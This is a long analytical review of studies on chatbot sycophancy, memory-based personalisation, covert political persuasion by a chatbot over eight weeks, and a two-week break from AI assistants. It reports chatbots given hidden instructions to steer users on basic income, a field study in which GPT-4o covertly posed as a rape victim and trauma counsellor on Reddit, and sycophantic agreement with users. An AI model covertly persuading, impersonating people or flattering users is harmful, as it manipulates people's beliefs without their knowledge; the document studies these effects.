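The way a chatbot builds its memory also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history across five models, using invented conversations in which the user held a misconception. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. This may be because a summary keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion around it.

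The effect also depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models offered more emotional validation and hedged more when they had information about the user, but on posts from the same Reddit forum, they were no more likely to accept the user's account of the situation. A study that recorded only one of these behaviours could miss a change in the others.

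### Five days with and without personalisation

If memory changes a chatbot's answers, it might also change how people respond to it. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this in the five-day trial described earlier. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. One received no information about them, one received a summary of their earlier sessions, and one received a profile based on a long survey about their personality, values, work and recent life. Everyone took the survey.

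Participants rated both personalised chatbots as clearly more tailored to them than the ordinary one (d = 0.67 for the chatbot with memory and 0.79 for the one with a survey profile). But most of their other ratings rose at a similar rate in all three groups.

| Rating after each session | Average rise per session, ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 points |
| Competence of the chatbot | 0.14 points |
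| Usefulness of the chatbot | 0.14 points |
| How intimate or deep the conversation was | 0.11 points |
| Willingness to act on that day's advice | 0.08 points |

People rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of their relationship with the chatbot. Between the first session and the fifth, the average rose by about 0.6 of a step, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper's effect sizes are about three times as large because the researchers divided by the day-to-day variation in each person's answers instead of the spread between people.

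Memory did not detectably make closeness grow faster. Kirk and colleagues likewise found no effect of chat history on the chatbot's appeal or on health. But the margin of error in the five-day trial allows for a memory effect of up to 0.09 points per session, which is more than half the rise that all groups shared. Memory also had little time to have an effect, since it could influence only four of the five conversations.

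People with the memory chatbot increased the amount of personal information in their messages faster than people with the ordinary one, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. If this finding holds up, the difference could matter more over a longer period, as people tell a chatbot more because it remembers and it then has more to tailor its answers to. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the difference in the average number of disclosures narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

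The groups also differed in their willingness to act on advice, but this difference was there from the start. After the first session, people with the memory chatbot scored 0.34 points lower than those with the ordinary one, and people with the survey-based chatbot scored 0.39 points lower. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result for the memory chatbot, which had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions may be responsible. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, both personalised chatbots had a long set of rules on tailoring their replies and were told to match the user's tone and avoid dramatic language. A fair test of memory would give every group the same instructions and vary only the information the chatbot has about the user.

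### The paperclip task

To measure overreliance, Akbulut and colleagues asked people after the last session to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They told participants they would earn 10 cents for each physically possible use and another $2 if the whole list was valid. Participants could open a box of 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, ten of which the researchers had classed as impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers then counted how many of the ten impossible suggestions each person copied.

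The three groups copied about the same number of impossible suggestions. The estimates are precise enough to make it unlikely that either kind of personalisation added more than about 0.6 per person. But people with the memory chatbot accepted about 0.5 more of the possible suggestions (p = 0.027), which would be sensible if it isn't a chance result.

The task is a weak measure of whether people had come to rely on the chatbot for personal advice. Most adults know that a paperclip won't slice bread, but the man with the unhappy sister can't check a chatbot's advice so easily. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. One is replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do. People did the task only once, after day five, so the results can't show whether overreliance grew.

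### Comfort with asking other people

Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a friend, an acquaintance, an expert or an AI chatbot for personal advice. Afterwards, they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants who used the ordinary or memory chatbot became less comfortable asking people, but those who used the survey-based one did not.

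The AI question in the first survey was about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, while the one in the second was about the chatbot participants had just used for five days, so the answers don't measure a change in attitudes to AI in general. The questions about people kept the same wording, so a wording change can't explain the drop in those answers. But participants had spent the week discussing relationships that drained them, people who had hurt them and conversations they dreaded. Those topics might have made them warier of asking a friend even if they had written about them in a notebook instead.

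The difference between the groups has firmer support because participants were randomly assigned. The published figures imply that people with the survey-based chatbot ended about 0.23 points more comfortable with experts on a seven-point scale than people with the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a file on its user feels more like a machine, and so is a poorer substitute for a person. They did not test this explanation, and a difference this small should be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

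### What "repeated exposure" can mean

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that several of the changes over time were "driven primarily by *repeated exposure*" and not by personalisation. The evidence for the second half of this claim is the comparison between groups. The first half is harder to establish, because all three groups had five conversations. Their shared rise could have several sources:

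change from day 1 to day 5 = effect of four more conversations + effect of answering the same questions again + effect of a different topic + effect of anything else that happened that week

Comparing the three groups removes everything on the right-hand side that they share, including the effect of the extra conversations, all of which remains in a comparison of day five with day one.

The topics are a particular concern because the paper lists them in a fixed order. On day one, people described their ideal relationship in general terms. On day five, they planned a difficult conversation with someone they knew. Advice about a specific conversation is easier to act on than advice about ideals, so willingness to act might have risen even if the chatbot had made the same impression every day. The change in topics could also explain the growing intimacy. Shuffling the topics would have solved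 this problem without any drawback.

Practice could also contribute, since people may rate the chatbot as more competent once they learn what to ask it. This is an effect of repeated use, but it might level off within a week, while attachment might keep growing.

Dropout may have exaggerated the average rise in closeness but did not create it. The researchers analysed data from 992 of the 1,107 people who started, and those who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to leave. But to cancel the rise, the 115 missing people would have had to feel about 1.3 points less close after every session, which is hardly possible on a seven-point scale.

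Two more groups would have helped. One could have had a single conversation, on day five, about that day's topic. Comparing their ratings with those of people having their fifth conversation would have shown what the first four added. The other group could have written about the same topics without AI. They couldn't have rated their closeness to a chatbot, but they could have rated how comfortable they were asking friends for advice, which would have shown whether the chatbot or the topics caused the drop.

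### Measuring the chatbot and the user together

The MIT and Penn State study measured only how conversation history changes a chatbot, while the DeepMind trial measured effects on users but not whether their chatbots became more agreeable. A single study could measure both by randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without memory, under the same instructions, and letting them choose their own topics.

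Every few days, the researchers would copy each participant's context and use the copy to ask the chatbot a fixed set of test questions, without the participant seeing them. Some questions should describe a user who was in the right, so that warranted agreement doesn't count as sycophancy. Asking each question again with the memory removed would show how much that person's history had changed the answer. For 992 people, ten questions on five occasions would produce 49,600 replies with memory and another 49,600 without, which software can collect and score. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which users would judge the replies to test questions in their own chat windows.

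On the same days, participants would report how sure they were of their views, whom they had asked for advice and what they had done about it. The researchers could then see whether a chatbot became more agreeable before its user became more certain. Even then, the user's growing certainty could be making the chatbot more agreeable. For example, a man who grows surer that his family treats him badly will sound surer in his messages, which the chatbot's memory will record.

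A third group could help separate the two directions. Its chatbot would have memory, but the researchers would adjust it until its answers to the test questions were no more agreeable than those from a fresh session. If people with the unadjusted memory chatbot became more certain and this group did not, the extra agreement would be the likely cause. If both groups changed equally, something else about being remembered would have to explain the change.

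## Eight weeks of covert persuasion compared with one open attempt

In most of the trials described so far, the researchers chose the topic, so the behaviour they were studying came up in nearly every conversation. Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot for whatever they liked and counted how often the behaviour occurred. They were studying persuasion, so their chatbot argued against the user's opinion instead of affirming it as a sycophantic one would. They also gave some people a single openly persuasive conversation, which let them compare a typical laboratory result with the effect of ordinary use in the same sample.

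### How the experiment worked

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and saved histories. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user chose the advanced option. Users could also upload a file of preferences and past conversations from the chatbot they normally used.

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. After about four weeks of use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of those still active to one of three groups.

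| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue about basic income | Not part of the main comparison |
| One open attempt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, about basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Placebo |

Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences about a universal basic income when a conversation concerned jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It was to do so "at most once per conversation, briefly", and only if there was a natural opening. The chatbot took the side opposite to the user's earlier answers, or a random side if the user had been neutral. For example, an opponent of basic income who asked how to pay the rent after losing some shifts might get a list of suggestions and then a remark that a regular payment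 to everyone would help in months like this. 903 people were assigned to hear arguments against basic income and 519 to hear arguments for it.

### A tenfold difference

The main outcome combined three questions about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect towards the side the chatbot argued | 0.034 SD | 0.358 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.000 to 0.069 SD | 0.305 to 0.412 SD |
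| Same effect on a yes-or-no policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was equivalent to about one person in twenty moving one point on a five-point scale, while the open conversation's effect was equivalent to half of the participants moving one point. The SD figures are a safer comparison than the yes-or-no results, because the researchers had not decided in advance how to convert five-point answers into yes or no.

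The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Because the team had predicted its direction, they used a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which counts only differences in that direction as evidence. The usual two-sided test would have given a borderline result.

The two effects were also measured after different delays. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, while those in the covert group might have last encountered the argument weeks before. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Unfortunately, this means nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect was left a month later, though it was large enough to follow.

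### How seldom the subject came up

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it relates somewhat to many everyday questions. About 1.8% of conversations on their service concerned economic problems and another 4.5% everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Even so, few people received much persuasion.

| What happened in the covert group | Figure |
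|---|---|
| Conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income | 3.4% |
| People who encountered at least one mention | About 60% |
| People who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side | 44% |
| Conversations containing such an argument, per person, over eight weeks | 1.2 |

Some mentions didn't count as arguments because the chatbot hedged or failed to take its assigned side. The models were also more likely to bring up the policy when assigned to favour it. In the first week, 29% of people assigned to hear arguments for basic income encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those assigned to hear arguments against it.

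The experiment does not test eight weeks of regular persuasion, because participants had an average of only 1.2 persuasive conversations, far too few to show what repetition does. In the weekly surveys, which asked one of the three questions, the researchers found no sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks, but most people had too little exposure for that to happen. Exposure also grew slowly until 9 September, when the team added a lead story to everyone's daily news digest. A week later, they added suggested conversation starters. They chose both because they created openings for the topic. Much of the exposure therefore came in the last three weeks, which made a steady rise in the effect from the first week unlikely.

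### Adjusting for exposure

If rarity were the whole explanation, the people who did encounter the argument should have moved about as far as those who had the open conversation. To check this without undoing the random assignment, the researchers divided one difference between groups by another:

effect on people who encountered the argument = effect of assignment on attitudes ÷ effect of assignment on encountering the argument

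Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share who encountered an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.067 SD. The paper reports 0.068 SD, calculated from unrounded figures, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.136 SD.

The calculation assumes that assignment changed attitudes only by exposing people to at least one such argument. This is doubtful, because some people encountered only hedged mentions, which may also have moved them a little. If so, the 0.034 came from more than 51% of people, and 0.068 is too high. The calculation also assumes that nobody encountered the argument only because they were in the control group. This is fairly safe, since fewer than 1% of people with an unmodified chatbot encountered it at all.

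The adjustment doubles the effect, but it is still only about a fifth as large as the effect of an open conversation, and the top of its interval is well below 0.36. Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect was larger for people who were likely to receive more persuasion. They replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment through the persuasive chatbot and counted how often it raised basic income. The third of people with the highest counts later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger.

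This is weaker evidence than it looks. If every persuasive conversation added the same amount, 0.034 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.028 SD, the top third would be only about 0.03 SD ahead of the bottom third. In a bell-shaped distribution, those two groups are about two standard deviations apart, so the effect would rise by roughly 0.015 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure. The reported interval for that figure, −0.045 to 0.038, includes both zero and 0.015. The data are therefore compatible with extra exposure adding nothing and with every conversation adding the full 0.028 SD.

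### Why exposed people moved so little

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from fading. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers looked at the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey.

| Who and when | Effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the covert chatbot | 0.034 SD |
| People who encountered the argument | 0.068 SD |
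| People who encountered the argument, among those with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| People who had just had the open conversation | 0.36 SD |

Each row is at least double the one above it. If the figures are right, low exposure, fading and the difference between a passing remark and a whole conversation contribute about equally to the tenfold gap. The third row is the least certain, because its standard error is 0.05 SD and people who bring up money the day before a survey may be unusual.

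In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one. But another experiment suggests that much shorter messages can keep most of their effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made one group of chatbots write about as briefly and slowly as human debaters. Their messages averaged 55 words instead of 294, yet the chatbots lost only about 30% of their effect on political attitudes.

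Those short messages were still part of a conversation entirely about the policy. A person worried about rent may skip two sentences on economic policy in the middle of the reply, or read and forget them. This seems a more likely reason for the weak effect than length, though an experiment would have to vary length and subject separately to test this.

Secrecy probably does not explain why the hidden instruction on basic income had so little effect. Velez and colleagues also hid the instruction in their earlier social-media test, but there participants were asked to discuss the subject, and the chatbot could argue at length that social media is good for mental health. The effect was 0.168 SD, about five times as large as the effect on basic income. A chatbot can evidently change people's minds without their knowing that it is trying to, provided that the conversation is about the subject.

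### How much of the effect lasts

The social-media test is also the source of the earlier estimate that people retained about 60% of an effect over three weeks. With the answers from both surveys on the same scale, the effects are 0.173 and 0.101 SD, and retention is 58%. The fall of 0.072 SD has a standard error of 0.038, so the evidence for a decline is borderline. A rough 95% range for the retained fraction is 20% to 97%. The test was not preregistered, and between a third and a half of participants missed any given survey, at similar rates in both groups.

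Later surveys found effects of 0.06 to 0.08 SD five to eight weeks after the first survey, and 0.03 SD at about nine weeks. If people kept 60% of the effect every three weeks, about 0.036 SD would remain after nine weeks, so the estimates fit steady fading. But their standard errors are around 0.04 SD, so they also fit many other patterns.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited far longer to follow up. In September 2026 they contacted people who had discussed a UK policy with a chatbot or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, with ten months the most common gap. Among the 2,782 who replied, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

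If 60% of the change lasted through each three-week period, less than a tenth of one percent would remain after ten months. Either fading slows down, leaving a small part of the change roughly permanent, or retention is higher than 60%. A constant 87% every three weeks would leave about the right amount and is within the range from the social-media test. If every conversation leaves a small permanent change, the effect on daily users can build up for years, whereas it eventually levels off if each change fades at a constant rate.

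How long persuasion lasts also varies with the subject and the method. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction was still there two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on charitable giving after four and a half months.

These numbers can replace some of the invented ones in the accumulation model. Retention of 60% over three weeks is about 97.6% a day. If someone had one persuasive conversation every day for 56 days, the formula would give a total of 31 times the effect of a single conversation. People in the covert group averaged only 1.2 conversations, or 0.022 a day, so their total should be about 0.67 times the effect of one (31 × 0.022). For that total to equal 0.034 SD, one covert conversation must have had an effect of about 0.05 SD.

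An effect of 0.05 SD is small, but the same formula predicts a shift of about 1.6 SD from one such conversation a day, enough to turn many opponents of a policy into supporters. A shift that large is hard to believe, because people would tire of the subject, notice the pattern or reach the end of the scale long before then. Still, the prediction shows how heavily the result depends on the exposure rate. The observed 0.034 SD is good evidence about rare persuasion but very weak evidence about frequent persuasion.

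### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group were slightly more suspicious of the chatbot than those in the control group. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for being biased. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Each difference is about 0.12 SD, so the hidden instruction changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of basic income. All four differences were only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several questions.

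People in the covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Their reluctance to continue did not show up in their behaviour, but the payment for holding ten conversations a week could easily have hidden it. Outside the study, someone who finds a free chatbot slightly preachy can switch to another free one.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to make persuasion both effective and unnoticed. They argue that raising politics more often or arguing harder would increase the effect but also make users more suspicious. To support this, they took 437 real messages that had prompted a covert remark and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. A reward model, software trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. The argument is reasonable,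 but the reward model is only a substitute for users' own judgments, and the experiment tested just one level of covert persuasion. Several groups with increasingly forceful instructions would have shown how quickly suspicion grows compared with influence.

### Do laboratory studies overstate influence?

Chatbots can be very persuasive in a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and research them in advance. Chatbots still moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised donations by about 7 pence, and a conversation with a chatbot by 21 pence. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language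 Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Critics mostly accept these results but question whether anyone outside a paid study would have the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* treats persuasion as two steps, since a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Including the cost of reaching people, it estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. That is a real saving, but much smaller than laboratory results would suggest.

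In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots for text messages reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

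His evidence from the election results is less convincing. Republican groups accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, and polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But many things affect an election, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Most of the money also went on AI-generated advertisements, which differ from conversations with a chatbot.

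Tadepalli and Simon mainly consider campaigns that have to win strangers' attention. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has its users' attention for part of every day. The eight-week experiment covers this second situation and shows that attention isn't enough, because people seldom talk about the subject the persuader cares about. Commercial chatbots would face the same difficulty. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about one in ten thousand.

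Experiments may also underestimate what chatbots could do. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that real-world influence currently lags behind laboratory results, but points out that ethical limits may keep researchers from seeing the models' full ability. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o secretly on the forum itself, where it reached the 98th percentile. Its accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

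This field result exceeds a laboratory one, though the two percentiles measure different things. People go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the chatbot never had to change the subject. In that respect, the result fits the eight-week experiment, where the chatbot persuaded people well once they were discussing the policy with it.

The eight-week design limited persuasion in ways that a determined company might not. The instruction allowed one or two sentences, the team had not trained the models to be more persuasive, and people had known the chatbot for only four weeks when the persuasion began. They also knew that the study might expose them to persuasion, which may have put them on guard. Other features made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have strong feelings about basic income, the researchers added prompts that created openings for it, and payment kept people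 talking. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

The experiment supports the claim that single-session studies exaggerate how much a company would change people's views by quietly adding one political instruction to its chatbot. It gives no reason to doubt those studies' estimates of how a conversation affects someone who has it, since the open attempt worked well on the same people. But multiplying the open attempt's effect by the share of people exposed would still have given a forecast about five times too high. Adjusting for exposure is therefore necessary, but it is enough only if the laboratory conversation also resembles the one people have at home.

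### How far the result applies to sycophancy

Sycophancy in daily use could still do more harm than covert persuasion did, because the main obstacle to covert persuasion is much smaller for sycophancy. The covertly persuasive chatbot had to wait for a conversation about money and then steer it towards a policy. A sycophantic chatbot can agree whenever a user expresses a view or describes something they have done, without changing the subject. The man who missed his sister's birthday dinner raises the matter himself, and the whole reply can be about why he was right. This is an inference from how the two behaviours work, since none of the experiments described here compared them in the same people's ordinary use.

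The difference in exposure may also be modest for political opinions. According to Anthropic, conversations that touch on politics, public policy or social issues make up 5.75% of US use of Claude. Participants in the eight-week experiment had about 64 conversations each during the treatment period. If 5.75% of those had touched on such issues and the chatbot had agreed with the user every time, it would have agreed with each person about politics fewer than four times in eight weeks, spread over several issues. That is about three times as often as the covert group encountered its argument, but still rare. Sycophancy about personal decisions or the quality of someone's work could be far more common, but how often users encounter it in ordinary use is unknown.

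The covert chatbot also tried to move people away from their own view, whereas a sycophantic one can only make them hold it more firmly. A study of sycophancy would therefore need to measure certainty as well as opinion. People in the covert group noticed some bias in a chatbot that disagreed with them, but Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. The suspicion that limits covert persuasion may therefore do little to limit flattery.

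The effects of repeated agreement may not accumulate, however. The covert remarks all concerned one policy, but a sycophantic chatbot might approve of a quarrel one day, a business plan the next and a poem the day after. Each reply could make the user surer of that one thing without adding to the effect of the others. For the effects to build up, the replies would also have to increase something more general, such as the user's confidence in their own judgement or trust in the chatbot. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found a shift towards the chatbot as a source of advice, but no detectable rise in how highly people thought of themselves.

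## Two weeks without AI assistants

The trials described so far gave people a chatbot the researchers had chosen, so they measured the effects of adding a new chatbot. A deactivation experiment, in which people stop using AI for a while, can show how an established habit affects them. Dora Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student who led one, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many studies had looked at people starting to use AI, while her team wanted to understand sustained use.

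Trials that add chatbot use measure something different from trials that remove it. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Those who did so became lonelier than people who carried on as usual. According to Fortune (2026), they also ate more meals alone, although they enjoyed the conversations. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students, in which a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Neither trial shows whether someone who has asked ChatGPT about recipes and spreadsheets every day for two years would have a different social life without it.

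Surveys can follow established users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of companion chatbots predicted lower well-being, but without random assignment, this doesn't show that the chatbots caused it.

A short break can still miss effects that are slow to fade. In the accumulation model, with r as the retention from one day to the next, a two-week break gives

share of the accumulated effect that the break reveals = 1 − r^14

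The break reveals nearly all of the effect if r is 0.5, about half if r is 0.95, and 29% if r is 0.976, the daily value estimated from the social-media persuasion test. Other effects could appear at once, such as having a free hour that used to be spent on the chatbot.

### Breaks from Facebook and Instagram

Economists developed this design for social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' well-being rose, and they spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

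A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election found a small benefit. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, paid some of 19,857 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A parallel experiment on Instagram found an improvement of 0.041 SD, which was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

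The 2020 experiment also tracked some participants' phone use. About three-quarters of the time they saved on Facebook went to other apps, so they gained less time offline than self-reports in the 2018 experiment had suggested. When the researchers analysed their data with non-experimental methods, the estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### How the break from AI worked

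*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with 625 US ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

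The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. Everyone installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services and checked their list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on a phone. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone could avoid detection unless they admitted it in a survey.

Participants answered six surveys, one about a week before the break, four during it and one two weeks after it ended. In eleven daily surveys, one before the break and ten during it, they also reported their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

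The control group's one-day break reduces two problems. Without it, only the treatment group would have known that the study was about giving up AI, and its members might have reported the benefits they thought the researchers expected. People who had hoped to be paid for a break might also have left if they didn't get one. However, the break makes the two groups slightly more alike, so the study measures the effect of 13 extra days without AI instead of 14.

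### More contact and slightly less loneliness

| Outcome | Two-week break minus one-day break | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.053 |
| People interacted with each day (daily surveys) | +0.15 SD | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising (daily surveys) | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
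| Time spent working (daily surveys) | −0.05 SD | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | 0.016 |

The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD. Dolan points out that the researchers had planned the study to detect differences of at least 0.30 SD. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than that plan suggests. Still, studies that can barely detect an effect tend to overestimate it when they do. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a study this precise would get a significant result about one time in five, and the estimate would then be at least 75% too large.

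The larger estimate at the follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew. The first estimate averages four surveys taken during the break, while the second comes from a single survey that 442 people answered, and the two margins of error overlap heavily.

The researchers detected no effect on emotional state or overall well-being, but this doesn't rule out a benefit like the one from quitting Facebook. At the follow-up, the estimated improvement in emotional state was 0.076 SD, slightly more than the Facebook effect, but the margin of error was nearly twice the estimate. People may have worked the same hours and finished less without AI, so the result for working time doesn't mean that AI was useless at work.

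### What the daily surveys added

The daily surveys showed that the difference between the groups widened during the break, which surveys at only the start and end could not have shown. The difference grew by 0.014 SD a day for the number of people participants interacted with (p = 0.004) and by 0.024 SD a day for time spent socialising (p < 0.001). Both figures come from tests of the condition-by-time interaction, which are missing from the main results on advice-seeking in the three-week sycophancy trial.

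If the differences grew in a straight line around their averages, the gap in the number of people rose from about 0.06 SD on the first day to 0.24 SD on the last, and the gap in time spent socialising rose from roughly zero to 0.29 SD. Time spent socialising could therefore show a clear upward trend even though its average effect was not significant.

The gap widened gradually, which fits better with people slowly getting used to asking someone else, or making plans that took a few days to happen, than with people simply filling the time they used to spend on ChatGPT. Filling that time should have produced most of the change on the first day. At the end of the break, some participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the treatment group's answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, while 42.3%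 reported little or no change in their social lives.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether social contact after one week accounted for lower loneliness at the end. They found indirect effects through time spent socialising (−0.025 SD) and satisfaction with it (−0.054 SD). Measuring social contact before final loneliness is better than measuring everything at once, but it doesn't establish that socialising reduced loneliness, because people who already feel less lonely may also go out more.

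The daily surveys also have weaknesses. Only one came before the break, and a single day is a poor measure of a person's usual social life. Participants reported their own socialising, and the Facebook experiments show why phone tracking would have been a useful check. The trend was still rising when the break ended, but it couldn't have continued for long. At 0.024 SD a day, the gap would reach almost 9 SD in a year.

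### Long-standing users

The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021). If the published coefficient of −0.109 is for each standard deviation of account age, people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average became about 0.21 SD less lonely, while those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer hardly changed. This difference could reflect a cumulative effect of AI use, but it doesn't establish one.

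The evidence that long-standing users benefited from the break because of their long use is only suggestive, since the researchers randomly assigned the break but not the age of the account. Random assignment supports the claim that the break helped these users. But people who signed up for ChatGPT early may have different jobs, ages and friendships from those who signed up last spring. The early users might have benefited as much from a break in their first month.

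The amount of time people spent on AI each day made no difference (p = 0.965), which is also hard to reconcile with a simple cumulative effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Daily minutes might not measure this, since five quick questions that a user would once have asked a colleague could replace more conversation than an hour of editing. A better test would be to invite the newer users back after a year and randomly assign breaks again. If the break helped the same people more than it had the first time, longer use would be a more convincing explanation, although the chatbots would also have changed.

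### Unequal dropout

The control group's one-day break did not prevent unequal dropout.

| | Two-week break | One-day break |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Finished the last survey of the two weeks | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
| Answered the follow-up | 233 (76.1%) | 209 (65.5%) |

Money is a likely reason for the gap in completion. People in the treatment group could earn an $80 bonus for completing their break, while those in the control group could earn $5.71 and had finished their part after a day. In the Facebook experiment, the gap was only about two percentage points.

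To see how much this could matter, suppose that people in the treatment group had finished at the control group's rate. Then 227 of them would have reached the last survey instead of 263. The other 36 have no counterparts in the control group, whose similar members had already left. Nobody knows which 36 they are, but one can work out the most extreme possibilities for a simple comparison of the people who finished, assuming that loneliness follows a bell curve:

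| Who the 36 extra people were | Effect on loneliness without them |
|---|---|
| The least lonely people in the group | +0.15 SD |
| Similar to everyone else | −0.10 SD |
| The loneliest people in the group | −0.35 SD |

Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start would narrow this range, but the range would probably still include zero. Allcott and colleagues did a similar calculation for Facebook and found some improvement in emotional state even in the worst case, because dropout rates differed little between the groups.

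The extremes are very unlikely. Dropout could explain the whole effect only if the 36 people had ended about 0.73 SD less lonely than the other 227, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. But a difference of only 0.1 SD would move the result across the usual threshold for significance.

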